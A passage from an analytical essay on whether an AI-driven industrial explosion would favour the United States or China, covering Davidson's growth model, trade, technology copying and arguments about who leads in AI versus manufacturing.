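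|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

The equation gives A infinite output in year 10, so resource limits or construction times must slow A's growth before then. B would not reach infinite output until year 20.

Under these conditions, B needs a much larger AI advantage to overtake A than it would with ordinary exponential growth, where a somewhat faster rate and enough time would suffice. B's *k* must be more than twice A's, and against a rival 9.2 times B's size, it would have to be more than 9.2 times the rival's. With only a modest AI advantage, B would fall further behind every year.

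The United States has the advantage if growth speeds up mainly because of research by AI systems, since it has more computing power. China has the advantage if factories improve mainly by producing more machines, since it has the larger installed base. Experience curves for aircraft and other products give some support to learning through production, while the rapid progress of AI in data centres supports AI research as the main cause.

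### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries don't grow in isolation. When they trade freely, each benefits from the size of the whole bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output.

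Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that level. He estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and thinks a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. An eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's gives 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. China could also pass the threshold if it led in AI, especially if building the most capable systems required a large industrial expansion.

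China's lead in robots is much smaller when allied countries are counted together. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany had about 1.5 million industrial robots between them at the end of 2024, compared with China's 2 million. If the number of robots doubled every year, that ratio of 1.3 would be a lead of only five months. China's 2025 installations were about 2.7 times those of the four countries combined, which would be a lead of 17 months at the same growth rate. These smaller gaps matter only if the allies would pool their factories in a contest with China, and their large exports to China might discourage them from doing so.

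Breaking off trade would reduce a country's output because no country makes everything it needs. Without foreign suppliers, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year, it would regain its old level in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms.

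Assuming equal losses is a simplification, however. The United States depends on other countries for reducers and magnets, and China depends on other countries for advanced chips. If trade stopped, the country whose missing parts took longer to replace would lose more, so a country's share of world output only partly shows how well it could withstand a break in trade.

Davidson takes copying more seriously than either of these objections. A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph of how the results improved as the model used more computing power, and the announcement made similar systems easier to build. Rivals can also take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

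The two-country example shows why a leader might allow copying anyway. If A and B share all their technology, each grows at a rate set by their combined size. A stays twice as large as B, and after six years they reach 20 and 10. In isolation, they reach only 5 and 1.4. Cutting B off increases A's relative lead but leaves A with a quarter of the output it would have had by sharing.

A government that wanted to outgrow the world would therefore have to forbid its companies from making many profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort and finds two routes plausible. The United States and its allies might extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group might seize power in the leading country and block trade. His conclusions are tentative, and he is most uncertain about how fast technology would spread.

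Even a temporary lead might have permanent effects. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was far ahead when space industry became practical might claim most of the rest. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space. If it could not, expanding into space would preserve its lead but not enlarge it.

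### Who would lead

Analysts who disagree about which country leads are often measuring different things. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that Americans tend to define the competition as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do cognitive work as well as people. A country could develop AGI first and still make few of the world's robots.

Anthropic regards model capability as the most important part of the competition. It expects better models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in AI would extend to other technologies. If that lead also produced much better machines, China's present factories would lose some of their value. But Anthropic accepts that China could overcome having slightly weaker AI by using it sooner and more widely.

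Other analysts doubt that China's economy could support an industrial explosion. *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) blames weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation. These are serious problems for companies that need customers now, but they would matter less once investors wanted as many machines as possible. Idle plants could even help, because producers could convert them without displacing other production. A TIME commentary points to waste among China's more than 150 humanoid start-ups and argues that the United States could regain the lead, though it concedes that China is currently winning in robotics.

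The opposite view is that AI spreads faster than factories, because a developer can copy a trained model almost immediately but can't copy a plant and its suppliers that quickly. Dario Amodei holds a version of this view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, although he runs Anthropic, an AI company. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he warned that even if the US and China had equally good AI, China's "large industrial base" could help it take a commanding lead. He proposes denying China the chips, so he treats an AI lead as necessary because China already leads in industry.

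Luong adds that wide use in factories could improve Chinese AI, because each factory that installs a model produces data for improving the next model, and the better model spreads to more factories. The venture capital firm a16z thinks this cycle could make China's advantage in robotics virtually insurmountable. a16z is arguing as an investor for more spending on American robots, and the data from robot arms already in use give its claim little support. Luong also quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

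History offers better support for the idea that using a technology matters more than inventing it. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) examines three industrial revolutions and concludes that countries rise by spreading a widely useful technology through many industries. The first practical electric generators for industry appeared in the 1870s, but electricity took about five more decades to raise overall productivity. France struggled to adopt British machines during the first industrial revolution because it lacked mechanical engineers to maintain and adapt them.

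Ding's theory favours the country whose schools and technical associations give many people the relevant engineering skills, which is not necessarily the country with more factories. By this account, the United States did well with both electricity and computers. AI could break this historical pattern if it supplied the engineering skills itself. A country that copied a model would then be much closer to being able to use it, and the number of machines available to the model would matter more.

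Davidson thinks most manufacturing after AGI would take place outside the United States, even if the country had a large lead in AI, because most of the world's workers and factories are abroad. In his example, American AI systems show workers in Germany how to make robots with the machines they already have. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany, and production remains spread across the world.

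The incentive to cooperate could be strong. Suppose each unit of output needs one unit of machinery and one of AI. Country A has nine units of machinery and one of AI, and Country B has one of machinery and ten of AI. Each can produce only one unit alone, but together they can produce ten, nine of them in Country A. Real factories can substitute some AI for machinery, so the gain from cooperation would be smaller, but most of the production would still be where the machines are.

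The same reasoning applies to China only if it can get enough AI, from American companies or its own. Forethought notes that banning American AI companies from selling abroad would greatly reduce their revenue and could hand foreign customers to Chinese competitors. A ban limited to China would cost them less, but Chinese developers would try to fill the gap. If their models were only a few months behind and they had enough chips to run them, China could lose the race to AGI and still build more of the world's machines. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill raise this possibility for authoritarian governments in general in Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, and also discuss whether such governments have a structural advantage in the industrial explosion.

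Having the factories would not guarantee China or Germany most of the profits. An American company with the only suitable AI could charge monopoly prices and keep much of the gain. If several AI companies competed, the factory owners would keep more of it. American companies might also use their profits to buy factories abroad. In a conflict, though, location would probably matter more than ownership, because a government can take over the plants on its own territory.
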